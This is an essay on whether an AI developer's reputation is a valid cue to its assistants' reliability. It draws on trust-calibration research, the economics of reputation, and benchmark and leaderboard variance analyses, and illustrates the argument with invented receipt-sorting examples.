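# Whether a developer's reputation is a valid cue to an AI system's reliability

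## Reputation, reliability and calibrated trust

A user cannot see directly how often an AI assistant gets things right, but can nearly always see who made it. Suppose a bookkeeper wants help sorting receipts into tax categories and is choosing between two assistants with the same price and similar interfaces. One comes from a company that has been in the news for years, and the other from a developer he has never heard of. Many people in his place would lean towards the famous one, and the question is whether the name gives them a good reason to.

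People fairly clearly do lean on a developer's reputation. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Of those who knew OpenAI's ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it among the three platforms they trusted most, and for Google's Gemini the figure was 60%. For Anthropic's Claude, which fewer respondents had heard of, it was 41% among non-users and 76% among users. Zou plausibly attributes the incumbents' lead among non-users to brand recognition, but cannot tell whether using an assistant raises trust or whether trusting people are more likely to start using one. The survey measured trust, with attention to how companies handle sensitive information, and did not measure how often any of the assistants was right.

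Developer reputation is what people believe about a developer from its record, its publicity and what others say about it. Reliability is how often a system does a given task correctly and without harm under stated conditions, so an assistant may be reliable with receipts and unreliable with case law. The bookkeeper cannot observe reliability, so he judges it by cues, which are things he can observe and take as signs of it, such as a logo, a friend's recommendation or a published test score.

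Cue validity is how much knowing a cue improves a prediction of actual reliability. Suppose someone guesses the accuracy of twenty receipt-sorting assistants and misses by ten percentage points on average. If learning the makers' names cut the average miss to six points, the name would have validity for that task, and if the miss stayed at ten, it would have none. Researchers often express validity as a variance share, the fraction of the differences in scores that the developer accounts for. Cue use is how much weight people give the cue, whatever its validity. Surveys mostly measure use, which can be high even when a cue has no validity. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 32.3% of respondents chose the AI tool's reputation as something that shaped their initial trust in AI-written code changes, compared with 57.5% for the expertise of the person who prompted the tool. *What Shapes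 User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) counted reputation as one of seven dimensions of students' trust, with perceived expertise and risk the strongest predictors.

Calibrated trust, finally, is trust that matches the system's actual reliability on the task, neither higher nor lower.

### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) propose a two-level model of how people judge a system they cannot inspect. They adapt the model from psychological work on how people judge one another's character. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own.

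On the micro level, one person judges one system. The system's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which it meets that person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. The person cannot observe this and infers a perceived trustworthiness from cues. Because standards and circumstances vary, the same system can have different actual trustworthiness for two people. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, and two patients, one with light skin and one with dark, who both want 90%. The classifier meets the standard only for the patient with light skin, so its maker's reputation cannot be an accurate cue for both.

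For perceived trustworthiness to match actual trustworthiness, the cues people rely on must be relevant and available, and they must detect those cues and use them correctly. A developer's reputation meets some of these four conditions much better than others.

A cue is relevant to the degree that it correlates with actual trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues give task performance as an example of a relevant cue and brand popularity as a less relevant one. They cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it, so it is weak evidence about AI companies. Popularity is also only one part of a reputation. How well a company's earlier models performed in use may be quite relevant, even if the publicity around them is not. Cues can also become less relevant over time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on cues such as performance figures, since conditions change. A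 company's name has no expiry date, and its reputation may rest on models that nobody runs any more.

A famous name's main strength as a cue is availability, because users see it on the screen and it brings a record to mind. An obscure maker's name is also on the screen but brings no record to mind. Nearly all of Zou's respondents (98.9%) knew ChatGPT, while 44.5% knew DeepSeek. In the model, a person fills in a checklist of standards, ticking some boxes, crossing out others and leaving the rest empty. Every box is empty before any evidence comes in, and an unknown name leaves them that way. The bookkeeper who reads "I don't know this company" as "this company is bad" has crossed out a box on no evidence. The cue he would most like to have, the error rate on receipts like his, is often unavailable, and I suspect this explains much of why people rely on names.

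People easily notice a developer's logo, but they overlook details that would make the name informative, such as which version of the model is running and how it performed in the developer's tests. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of information about training data that is available but easy to miss because it sits behind a barely visible link.

Correct use is the hardest of the four. Schlicker and colleagues expect people with little knowledge of the task or the system to misread cues, for example by taking a popular company's logo as a sign of high accuracy. People can also underestimate a system. Schlicker and colleagues cite findings that lay people give a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale testing, and that errors count for more at the start of use than later. Two wrong answers on the first morning could lead the bookkeeper to reject an unknown maker's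 system even if its error rate over thousands of receipts is low.

The macro level of the model describes how assessments of a system pass from one person to another. Schlicker and colleagues call a cue that comes directly from the system, such as the result of one's own test, a primary cue. A secondary cue comes from somebody else's assessment. For example, a developer tests its system and publishes a score, a certifier issues a label based on the score, and a manager recommends the system to staff because of the label. Reputation consists largely of secondary cues. They save a lot of work, since most people cannot evaluate technical documentation, but each reflects the standards of whoever produced it, and errors are hard to trace at the end of a long chain. A colleague may praise a system without knowing much about it, and a developer may publish accuracy but omit other measures. The data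 may also be fraudulent, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues cite and which involved a very well-known company. Ten recommendations that all rely on one press release amount to one piece of evidence.

Someone can use every cue properly and still be wrong, so Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness, from a justified one, which makes appropriate use of the cues the person had. If the bookkeeper had only the developer's long, good record to go on, his preference for its assistant was justified even if the assistant turns out to be poor at receipts.

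### Warranted cues

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, come at the problem from the side of the people who build AI systems and must decide what to show users. They call a trustworthiness cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- Truthfulness: the builder uses the cue truthfully, with no intent to deceive.
- Relevance: the cue reflects an attribute of the underlying model, which may be its ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it or the integrity of the process by which it works.
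- Calibration: the cue leads its intended users to well-calibrated trust in that attribute.

On their account, users' trust is likely to be calibrated if they are able and motivated to examine the cue carefully, or if they fall back on a well-founded rule of thumb. Almost everyone who goes by a maker's name relies on some version of the rule "well-known companies make good AI", so whether the name is a warranted cue depends mostly on whether that rule holds.

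Liao and Sundar also separate model-intrinsic cues, which come from the model or its development (outputs, performance metrics, explanations), from model-extrinsic cues, which come from social, organisational and industrial processes outside it (user reviews, audit trails, a regulator's findings). A developer's reputation is extrinsic. Liao and Sundar accept extrinsic cues as supporting evidence, but they distinguish trust in the model from trust in the company or brand, and the two can diverge quickly. To test calibration, they propose changing the model's quality and watching whether people's trust changes with it. A developer's name alone must fail this test among models from the same company, because the name stays the same while the model varies, so it can pass only in comparisons between companies.

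Liao and Sundar do find a use for reputation. In their worked example, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, the documentation describes where the training data came from, the principles the company follows and a certificate from a review board. Patients who will not read the details can rely on the source's reputation, and Liao and Sundar judge that rule of thumb well founded in this setting. Their judgement assumes that the builder is truthful, and the review board is the company's own. It also concerns a reputation backed by something specific, so it is compatible with Schlicker and colleagues' low opinion of mere brand popularity.

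Liao and Sundar recommend expensive cues to protect truthfulness. They reason, as evolutionary biologists do about animal signals, that a signal is hard to fake if those who lack the quality it indicates cannot bear the expense of sending it. A long record of audits and endorsements is expensive in this sense. Advertising also costs money, but a rich company can afford it as easily with a weak model as with a strong one, so the fame it buys does not distinguish between them.

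### High trust and calibrated trust

Suppose the bookkeeper runs 100 receipts through each assistant. In this invented case, the famous assistant sorts 80 correctly and the unknown one sorts 95. Checking a receipt takes one minute and always reveals a mistake. Each mistake that slips through adds ten minutes of work later.

| How he trusts | Famous assistant | Unknown assistant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
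| High trust in both: he checks nothing | 200 minutes | 50 minutes | 250 minutes |
| Low trust in both: he checks everything | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Trust by name: he checks only the unknown one | 200 minutes | 100 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Calibrated trust: he checks only the famous one | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 150 minutes |

With these costs, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one receipt in ten is wrong. Going by the name gives the worst result because he trusts one assistant too much and the other too little. If the accuracies were reversed, the same behaviour would give the best result of the four. Judging whether high trust in a famous maker is warranted therefore requires knowing the error rates.

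The literature on automation calls the two errors misuse and disuse. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) describe misuse as relying too much on a system because trust exceeds its trustworthiness, and disuse as passing up available help because trust falls short. Programmers risk both, according to *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), since over-trusting a coding assistant is dangerous and under-trusting one means missing productivity gains. Raising or lowering trust across the board reduces one error but increases the other. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make this point about explanations meant to increase trust in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. They argue that to avoid relying too much on a system, people must be able to identify reasons not to rely on it, and that making them less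 willing to rely on it in general does not give them this ability.

Schlicker and colleagues find that writers use "calibrated trust" variously to mean a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness, a match between trust and some characteristic of the system such as its accuracy, or correct behaviour, in which people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which applies their model to a university's chatbot and to ChatGPT, treats the match between actual and perceived trustworthiness as one facet of calibration. Scharowski and colleagues insist that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A bookkeeper may trust a system appropriately and still check none of its output when a deadline is an hour away.

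*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may not learn assistants' error rates simply by using them. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant and then revised their answers. They did not know that the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of error. The experiments did not vary the developer's name, and participants had only five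 conversations each. But people tend to consult an assistant about things they cannot easily check, so a mistaken belief about a developer could survive a good deal of use.

### What the name might predict

Reliability has several parts, and a company could earn a reputation for one of them without deserving it for the others.

Reliability depends on what a model does when it is unsure, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose two assistants each sort 80 of 100 receipts correctly. One guesses at the other 20 and gets them all wrong. The other abstains on 15, leaving them to the bookkeeper, and gets five wrong. If the bookkeeper checks nothing in advance, and spends one minute on each receipt left to him and ten minutes fixing each error later, he spends 200 minutes with the first assistant and 65 with the second. A reputation based only on the share of right answers would not distinguish them.

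Safety is a separate quality, measured by the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Its counterpart is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on harmful compliance and be useless. A company that is careful about safety may not have the most accurate model, and users may well confuse the two qualities. Liao and Sundar discuss why people trust a system more after it shows them explanations, even where they should not rely on it. They suggest that the explanations may strengthen trust in the intentions and process behind the model while its ability stays the same. A developer's reputation for good intentions could likewise increase users' confidence in how its model handles tax categories.

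### From a developer's record to a single answer

A company's record is evidence about whether its AI sorted a receipt correctly only if four conditions hold. The company's new model has to be similar in quality to the earlier models that the record covers. That general quality has to carry over to sorting receipts. The current version has to behave like the version that earned the praise, since companies change models after release. And the product has to run the model that the reputation belongs to, which a brand name does not guarantee.

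Each of these four steps loses some information. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and each stage depended linearly on the one before it and on nothing earlier, the correlation between the first stage and the last would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The 0.8 is invented, and the real steps are surely unequal, but several strong correlations in a row can still make a mediocre predictor.

All this tells the bookkeeper only how reliable the system is on average. As Schlicker and colleagues point out, a user who knows that a system is wrong 5% of the time still has to decide whether a particular output is among the 5%. The developer's name is the same for all hundred receipts, so it can't help the bookkeeper find the five that are wrong.

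## Why a developer's record might predict its next model

A company's past models could help predict its next one for two reasons. The same staff, data, training methods and release standards may lie behind all of them, and a company that would lose future sales by releasing a bad model has a reason to keep quality up. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes a similar distinction for sellers in general, between believing a seller to be something, such as competent, and expecting it to do something, such as take care. In everyday use a developer's reputation mixes the two, but they fail in different circumstances. A company may lose its best engineers while still having good reason to please its customers, or keep them but stop taking care once nobody is checking.

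### Common cause

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, says some producers can make good products more cheaply than others because of things they own or know, such as the machinery in a car repair shop or a skilled worker's training. An AI company's equivalents might be a carefully cleaned dataset, tests that catch faults before release, or engineers who have already trained several large models, and the company would presumably use them again for its next model. Shapiro mentions this cause only to set it aside so he can study reputation on its own, and applying it to AI companies is an analogy.

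If the analogy holds, Cabral's simplest model shows roughly how much a buyer can learn from a record. In the model, good sellers' products work more often than bad sellers', and the buyer, who cannot tell the sellers apart, revises an initial estimate by Bayes' rule after each product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI developers are good and half ordinary, and that 90% of a good developer's releases are reliable, compared with 60% of an ordinary developer's. A buyer who knows nothing about a developer should give its next model a 75% chance of being reliable. After four reliable releases, the odds that the developer is good are (0.9/0.6)⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the chance for the next model rises to 85%. If one of the four was unreliable, the chance is 74%, slightly lower than for a developer with no record.

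The perfect record adds only ten points because ordinary developers also release reliable models most of the time. A record can add less when developers are more alike. To the extent that AI companies hire from one another and train on the same public text, they share the causes of a good model, and a buyer learns little from knowing which company made it.

Developers also change. In one version of Cabral's model, a seller may switch type between periods. If there is a one-in-five chance that the developer with four reliable releases has switched since the last one, perhaps because a research team left, the 85% falls to 81%. Some practices may outlast a team, since a company can apply the same rules about which requests to refuse to a model it built quite differently.

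### When cheating does not pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, work out when the prospect of losing customers keeps a seller honest without help from the courts. They assume that managers care only about wealth, not honesty, and that customers can check only that a product meets some minimum quality before buying it. A firm can therefore profit by selling a minimum-quality product at the high-quality price. Its customers then find out and tell everyone, and nobody trusts the firm's promises again.

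Klein and Leffler show that the threat of such a boycott isn't enough to keep a firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. A firm that sells at cost earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it cheats. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so nobody supplies the better product they wanted. A firm stays honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the profits on future sales are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Money spent on equipment the firm cannot resell also helps deter cheating, because the firm loses that money if it has to leave the business.

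Shapiro turned this condition into a price rule in his working paper, and published the analysis as Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. Let *c* be the cost of the good product, *c*₀ the cost of the worst one a firm can sell, and *r* the interest rate over the time that customers take to catch on. Honesty pays if the price *p* satisfies

*p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

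Suppose an AI company sells a yearly subscription. Serving a customer well costs $100 a year, serving them with a lower-quality model costs $60, and customers take a year to notice. At 5% interest, the rule gives $102 as the lowest price at which the company has no incentive to cheat. If the company charges $105, honest service earns $5 every year, which is worth $105 today, counting this year's $5. Cheating earns $45 once and nothing afterwards. If the company charges $101, honest service is worth $21 and cheating $41, so the company cheats.

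The required margin is small here because discovery within a year is certain. Shapiro also considers attributes that are difficult to detect even after purchase, and gives safety features as his example. In the formula, *r* becomes *r* divided by the chance that customers detect the true quality in a given period. For the subscription company:

| Chance each year that customers notice the skimping | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
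|---|---|
| Certain | $102 |
| 1 in 2 | $104 |
| 1 in 10 | $120 |
| 1 in 100 | $300 |

If a company's skimping is discovered only once in a century, the threat of losing customers does little to deter it, because few customers will pay $300 for a service that costs $100 to provide.

Impatience also raises the price. A company that badly needs cash this year, and so discounts next year's income at 50%, would need $120 even if discovery were certain. Growth lowers the price because, as Klein and Leffler point out, a growing firm has more future sales to lose. If the subscription company expects 3% more customers each year, it needs a margin of about 78 cents, compared with $2 for a company of constant size. An AI company with thin profits today may therefore have a lot to lose if it expects large profits later.

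A firm that cheats may also rush to sell as much as it can before customers notice. Klein and Leffler calculate that at 5% interest, some price will still keep firms honest unless a cheating firm can expand its output more than twentyfold. An AI developer probably can't expand that much, because although software spreads quickly, running a model for each new customer takes computing hardware.

The argument fails if everybody knows when the firm will close. The firm would cheat in its final year, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers would therefore refuse to pay for quality that year, which makes the year before effectively the final one, and so on back to the present. Klein and Leffler note that an uncertain closing date can prevent this. The problem is less serious for a developer that retires one model on an announced date, as long as it keeps selling others under the same name.

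Klein and Leffler also give advertising more credit than the theory of expensive signals does. High margins attract competitors, so firms end up spending the expected profits on things that become worthless if they cheat, such as a logo, a conspicuous sign or an advertising campaign. This spending works like collateral, because even a rich company that advertises a weak model loses the value of the campaign if customers turn against the name. How much this should reassure a buyer again depends on how likely customers are to discover that the model is weak.

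### What a name covers, and who owns it

AI companies usually put one name on a series of products. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) treats the shared name as a bond, because if a new product is bad, customers may conclude that the established one is bad too, and the company loses sales of both. On this account, a developer that sells a tax assistant under the name of its popular chatbot risks the chatbot's sales if the assistant is bad, while an obscure developer has no popular product to put at risk.

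The result depends on what customers conclude from a failure, and other economists find the bond less dependable. Hakenes and Peitz find in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* that a firm may sometimes choose low quality even for products that share a brand. Rasmusen (2012) finds in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* that a firm can carry a reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. Several companies sell general-purpose chatbots, so under Rasmusen's assumptions a chatbot's reputation might do little to assure customers that the same developer's tax assistant is reliable.

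A name can also stay in use after the people who earned its reputation have left. In Tadelis (1999), *What's in a Name?*, a firm's only asset is its name, and owners can sell it without customers noticing. Tadelis finds no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, so customers have to allow for some bad firms using good names. The parallel with AI is weaker because the public usually hears when a famous AI company changes hands, though it is less likely to hear that the team behind last year's model has left.

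Firms with a bad reputation can also change their names. Klein and Leffler assume that a seller who cheats can't come back under a new name, but Cabral considers online markets where renaming is easy. Sellers whose products fail start again, so some of the unknown names in the market belong to sellers that have already failed. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that half of the sellers are good and that good sellers succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 60%. If each seller makes two sales and takes a new name after a failed first one, the chance that an unknown name belongs to a good seller is 44% instead of 50%. It is therefore reasonable to trust an unknown developer slightly less where anyone can easily set up a new name, though a six-point difference is hardly enough to justify rejecting the developer. People can also manufacture a good reputation. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Reputation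 Inflation* describes attackers who build up downloads, favourable ratings and a history of harmless releases before they slip malicious updates into AI software.

### Whether customers can punish an AI company

Fear of losing sales can push an AI company to make its model reliable only if customers notice the model's failures, trace them to the company and are able to leave.

Whether buyers notice depends on the kind of quality. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they buy from "experience" qualities, which they discover in use. Klein and Leffler's theory is about experience qualities. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added "credence" qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use. For example, a driver can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

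Users can check some qualities of an AI assistant quickly and others only much later, if ever. A programmer who runs a piece of generated code often learns within seconds whether it works. The bookkeeper may discover that a receipt is in the wrong tax category only if an inspector asks about it years later, and someone who follows mediocre medical advice may never find out. So the same company has a strong incentive to produce code that runs and a much weaker one to get tax categories right. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggested that customers cannot be relied on to sense the difference.

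Firms have less incentive to maintain quality when customers are poor at detecting it, but they may still have some. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studies markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after use. High-quality firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

Rare harms are harder for customers to detect. If one assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 1,000 and another in one out of 10,000, a person who asks 100 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous mistake from the worse assistant and about a 99% chance of seeing none from the better one. Customers could tell the two apart only by pooling many people's experiences. Klein and Leffler assume that they do this at no cost, which is optimistic for private conversations, and contract terms that restrict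 benchmarking can slow the pooling further. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argues that reputations work imperfectly because they reward quality only after a delay. If a company replaces its models quickly, customers may not learn a model's faults until its successor arrives.

A mistake is also poor evidence that a company has skimped, because the best models make mistakes too. Cabral shows that this makes honesty harder to sustain. Suppose good work costs a seller 60% of what a product that always works is worth to customers. If good products never fail, honesty is profitable only if the seller values a dollar in the next period at more than 60 cents today. If one good product in five fails anyway, the threshold rises to 75 cents. Customers who left forever after a single failure would ruin honest sellers too, so Cabral considers milder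 punishments, in which customers stay away for a while or only some of them leave.

Users can easily trace a failure to the maker when they use a company's own branded chatbot, but many other products run one company's model under another company's label. A bookkeeper whose accounting app makes a mistake may blame the app, his own instructions, or "AI" in general, and in each case the model's maker avoids most of the consequences. Klein and Leffler observe that when customers cannot identify the producer, the whole industry loses sales, and quality declines because no single firm bears the consequences of its own bad work.

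Customers' freedom to leave varies just as much. A person with a monthly subscription can switch in minutes. A business that has built its software around one model's habits would have to rebuild and retest it, and an employee whose employer chose the assistant may have no say. Switching also doesn't help if every rival makes the same mistakes. When someone stops using a free version, the company loses only what it hoped to gain from that person later. A company's incentive to keep its models reliable is therefore likely to be strongest when its customers are paying individuals who use its own app for work they can check, but other customers have more to fear from hidden errors.

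### Journalists as a check on developers

Journalists can notice some problems on customers' behalf. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, recall that Google's AI-written search answers suggested in May 2024 that people add non-toxic glue to pizza sauce. The suggestion spread on social media and then in the press, and Google adjusted the feature. They also cite Vox's reporting on clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI then removed the clauses. Companies evidently respond to bad publicity, though we can't tell from either case whether the next model was more reliable.

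Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a game-theoretic model to find out when publicity alone could make developers choose safety. Developers make either safe or unsafe products, and users adopt everything, adopt nothing or follow a media outlet's advice. A reliable outlet identifies a developer correctly 90% of the time in their standard setting and costs the user 0.1. An unreliable outlet is free but does no better than chance. A developer gains 0.4 from each adoption and pays 0.1 to make its product safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Developers and users gradually copy whichever strategies earn more.

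When a user adopts everything, an unsafe developer earns 0.4 and a safe one 0.3. When a user follows the reliable outlet, the safe developer earns 0.26 on average and the unsafe one 0.04. If all other users adopt everything, safe developers earn more once the outlet's followers exceed about 31% of users. But if every product is safe, a user who adopts everything earns 0.4, while one who pays for the reliable outlet earns 0.26. Users therefore stop paying for information, unsafe developers exploit them, and the information becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that the populations often repeat this cycle indefinitely.

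They also find that cooperation can collapse. Of nearly 1.2 million starting mixtures of strategies, 38.6% ended with every developer making unsafe products and nobody adopting them. Cooperation also broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25, when reliable information cost more than about 0.35, or when the reports were too inaccurate. In simulations with smaller populations, in which players occasionally tried a strategy at random, cooperation recovered even when all developers started out unsafe and all users started out refusing everything.

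The model leaves out biased outlets, users who follow several outlets at once, and harms to people other than the user. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues did not fit it to data about AI companies, so the percentages apply only to the game. The cycle is still a useful warning about reputations. A developer's name can be a valid cue partly because some people check its products, and anyone who relies on the name alone benefits from that checking. If nearly everybody relied on the name, the developer would have less reason to keep its products reliable.

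### A test from consumer products

For ordinary goods, researchers can check whether customers' ratings track quality. In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared average Amazon user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms, with scores from Consumer Reports, an American publisher of product tests. De Langhe says in CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016) that the better rated of two products performed better in the tests 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If both kinds of score roughly follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and user ratings would account for about 5% of the variation in test scores.

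The ratings did not predict resale prices either. Shoppers still gave the average rating far more weight than cues such as price and the number of ratings, and relied on it about as much when it came from a few people as when it came from many. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated the finding that people rely on ratings more than they should.

Other marketing researchers disputed what the low match means. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, argued that the low match was unsurprising on statistical grounds. Noise in either set of scores would indeed lower the match, so 57% may understate how well users judge. Itamar Simonson asked whether objective performance matters to buyers, and De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, in *Star wars*, replied that it does. It is hard to disagree with them about smoke alarms, or about an assistant that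 gives advice on medicines.

Many of these products have qualities that their owners seldom get to test. Someone may own a bike helmet for years without learning how well it protects a head, just as most users of an AI system don't see its rare failures. The theory of credence goods would predict weak ratings for such products.

De Langhe and colleagues found that, among products with equal Consumer Reports scores, premium brands got higher user ratings. If AI users similarly rate an answer higher when it appears under a famous name, their reviews will partly repeat the developer's reputation instead of testing it. Premium brands may still be a good guide to quality, because the comparison held the test scores constant and so doesn't show whether premium brands also did better in those tests.

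## How much the developer's name says about accuracy

Independent testers give many AI models the same questions and publish the scores. When the scores cover several models from each company, anyone can calculate how much of the difference between models is associated with the company that made them.

### The developer's share of the differences

Suppose four receipt-sorting assistants score 90, 80, 70 and 60. Their average is 75, and the squared distances from it (225, 25, 25 and 225) add up to 500. If one developer made the two best assistants and another made the two worst, the developers average 85 and 65. If every assistant scored its developer's average, the squared distances would add up to 400. The developer therefore accounts for 400 of the 500, a variance share of 80%. With the same four scores, if one developer had made the 90 and the 60 and the other the 80 and the 70, both would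 average 75 and the share would be zero.

More generally, a score is the sum of an overall average, an amount for the developer, an amount for the particular model and a remainder, such as luck with the questions. If *V* stands for the variance of each part,

developer's share = *V*(developer) / [*V*(developer) + *V*(model) + *V*(remainder)].

Predicting a model's score from its developer's average, instead of the average of all models, multiplies the typical error by √(1 − share). In the first example, the error falls from about 11 points to 5. Reducing it from 10 points to 6, as the bookkeeper might hope to do, requires a share of 64%. A share of 10% reduces it only from 10 points to 9.5.

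Small samples make a developer's name look more informative than it is. The four scores can be divided between two companies with two assistants each in three ways, in which the company's name accounts for 80%, 20% and 0% of the differences in scores. The average is 33%, so even a meaningless name would seem to account for a third of the differences on average. If names are assigned at random, the expected share is the number of developers minus one, divided by the number of assistants minus one.

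### Thousands of open models

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the scores of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, ran the leaderboard and scored the models on six tests, including graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics problems and instructions to follow exactly. The researchers divided the differences in scores among four factors: the test, the model's architecture (the family and generation it descends from), how it was tuned and packaged, and the contributor who submitted it. They also estimated how much came from combinations of these factors.

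The test accounted for 43.1% of the variance, because some tests are much harder than others. The contributor accounted for 8.6%, architecture for 4.2% and tuning for 1.9%. Combinations of these factors accounted for about 27%, and the remaining 15% was unexplained.

Test difficulty does not affect how models rank, since every model faces the same questions. Excluding the 43.1% of variance due to the test, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remainder, so knowing the contributor would reduce a typical prediction error of ten points to 9.2. The estimate is rather uncertain. With a second estimation method, the contributor's share of all variance was between 3% and 13%, and with simpler models that ignore combinations, it was between 13.8% and 15.8%. The contributor's share was larger than the architecture's in all of these checks.

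Model size mattered more than the contributor, with Hardy and colleagues linking about 40% of the variance to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That figure includes differences in how much size helps across tests and contributors, so it overlaps with the contributor's share and the two can't be added. A uniform effect of size accounted for 13.5% of all variance, or 26% with test difficulty left out. Contributors still accounted for 7.8% in the analysis that took size into account, so their share isn't due only to some of them submitting bigger models. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar open models would probably learn more from their sizes than from who uploaded them.

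It is doubtful how far these findings apply to OpenAI or Google. A contributor here is a Hugging Face account, combined with information on whether the model and the one it was built from are still available. Most of the 714 accounts belong to people and groups uploading open models rather than to large laboratories. Many entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor's share as the effect of a person, because it also reflects documentation habits and differences in training that they could not observe.

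Architecture partly reflects which company trained the base model, since a family such as Llama or Qwen has one original developer. Measured this way, the original developer's share looks smaller than the uploader's. But a company that trains its own models from scratch controls far more of what goes into them than someone who retrains a copy, so its name could be more informative. On the other hand, the large companies may resemble one another more than 714 assorted accounts do, which would make their names less informative.

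### The range within one company

For well-known companies, the most useful scores come from indexes that combine many tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in late October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). That put the three companies' best models within two points of each other.

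The range within a company is much wider. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new version, gives Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, a score of 36. The table lists it with other scores published in the weeks after the launch, including the 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

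| Developer | Scores on Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: 65; Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Claude Fable 5.1: 49; Claude Haiku 5.5: 36 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon: 59; Gemini 4 Argon: 50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 57; GPT-6.1 Sol: 55 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full: 50 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 32 |

The scores of Anthropic's four models span 29 points. Someone who picks Claude Haiku because Anthropic tops the ranking gets a model that scores ten points below the one from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that many Western users have never heard of. Haiku is presumably cheaper and faster, and it may be a sensible choice for receipts, but Fable's score isn't evidence of that. The table doesn't allow a proper estimate of how much of the variance in accuracy the developer explains, because news reports mostly cover the top models.

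Blind votes show a similar pattern. On the website Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, so their opinion of a company cannot affect the result. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall board with a rating of 1527, and the highest-rated Claude model had 1507. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 20 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 21 points above its newer Opus 4.8. Arena measures which answer people like, which is a loose guide to which is right.

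The size of the gap between developers also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis reports that when it moved to version 5 of its test, the gap between the top model and the best open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. This could be because the new version relies more on private questions, which companies cannot have included in their training data, or because it gives more weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. If the private questions were the main cause, the older public tests understated real differences between developers, and a famous name was a better guide to accuracy than the earlier scores implied.

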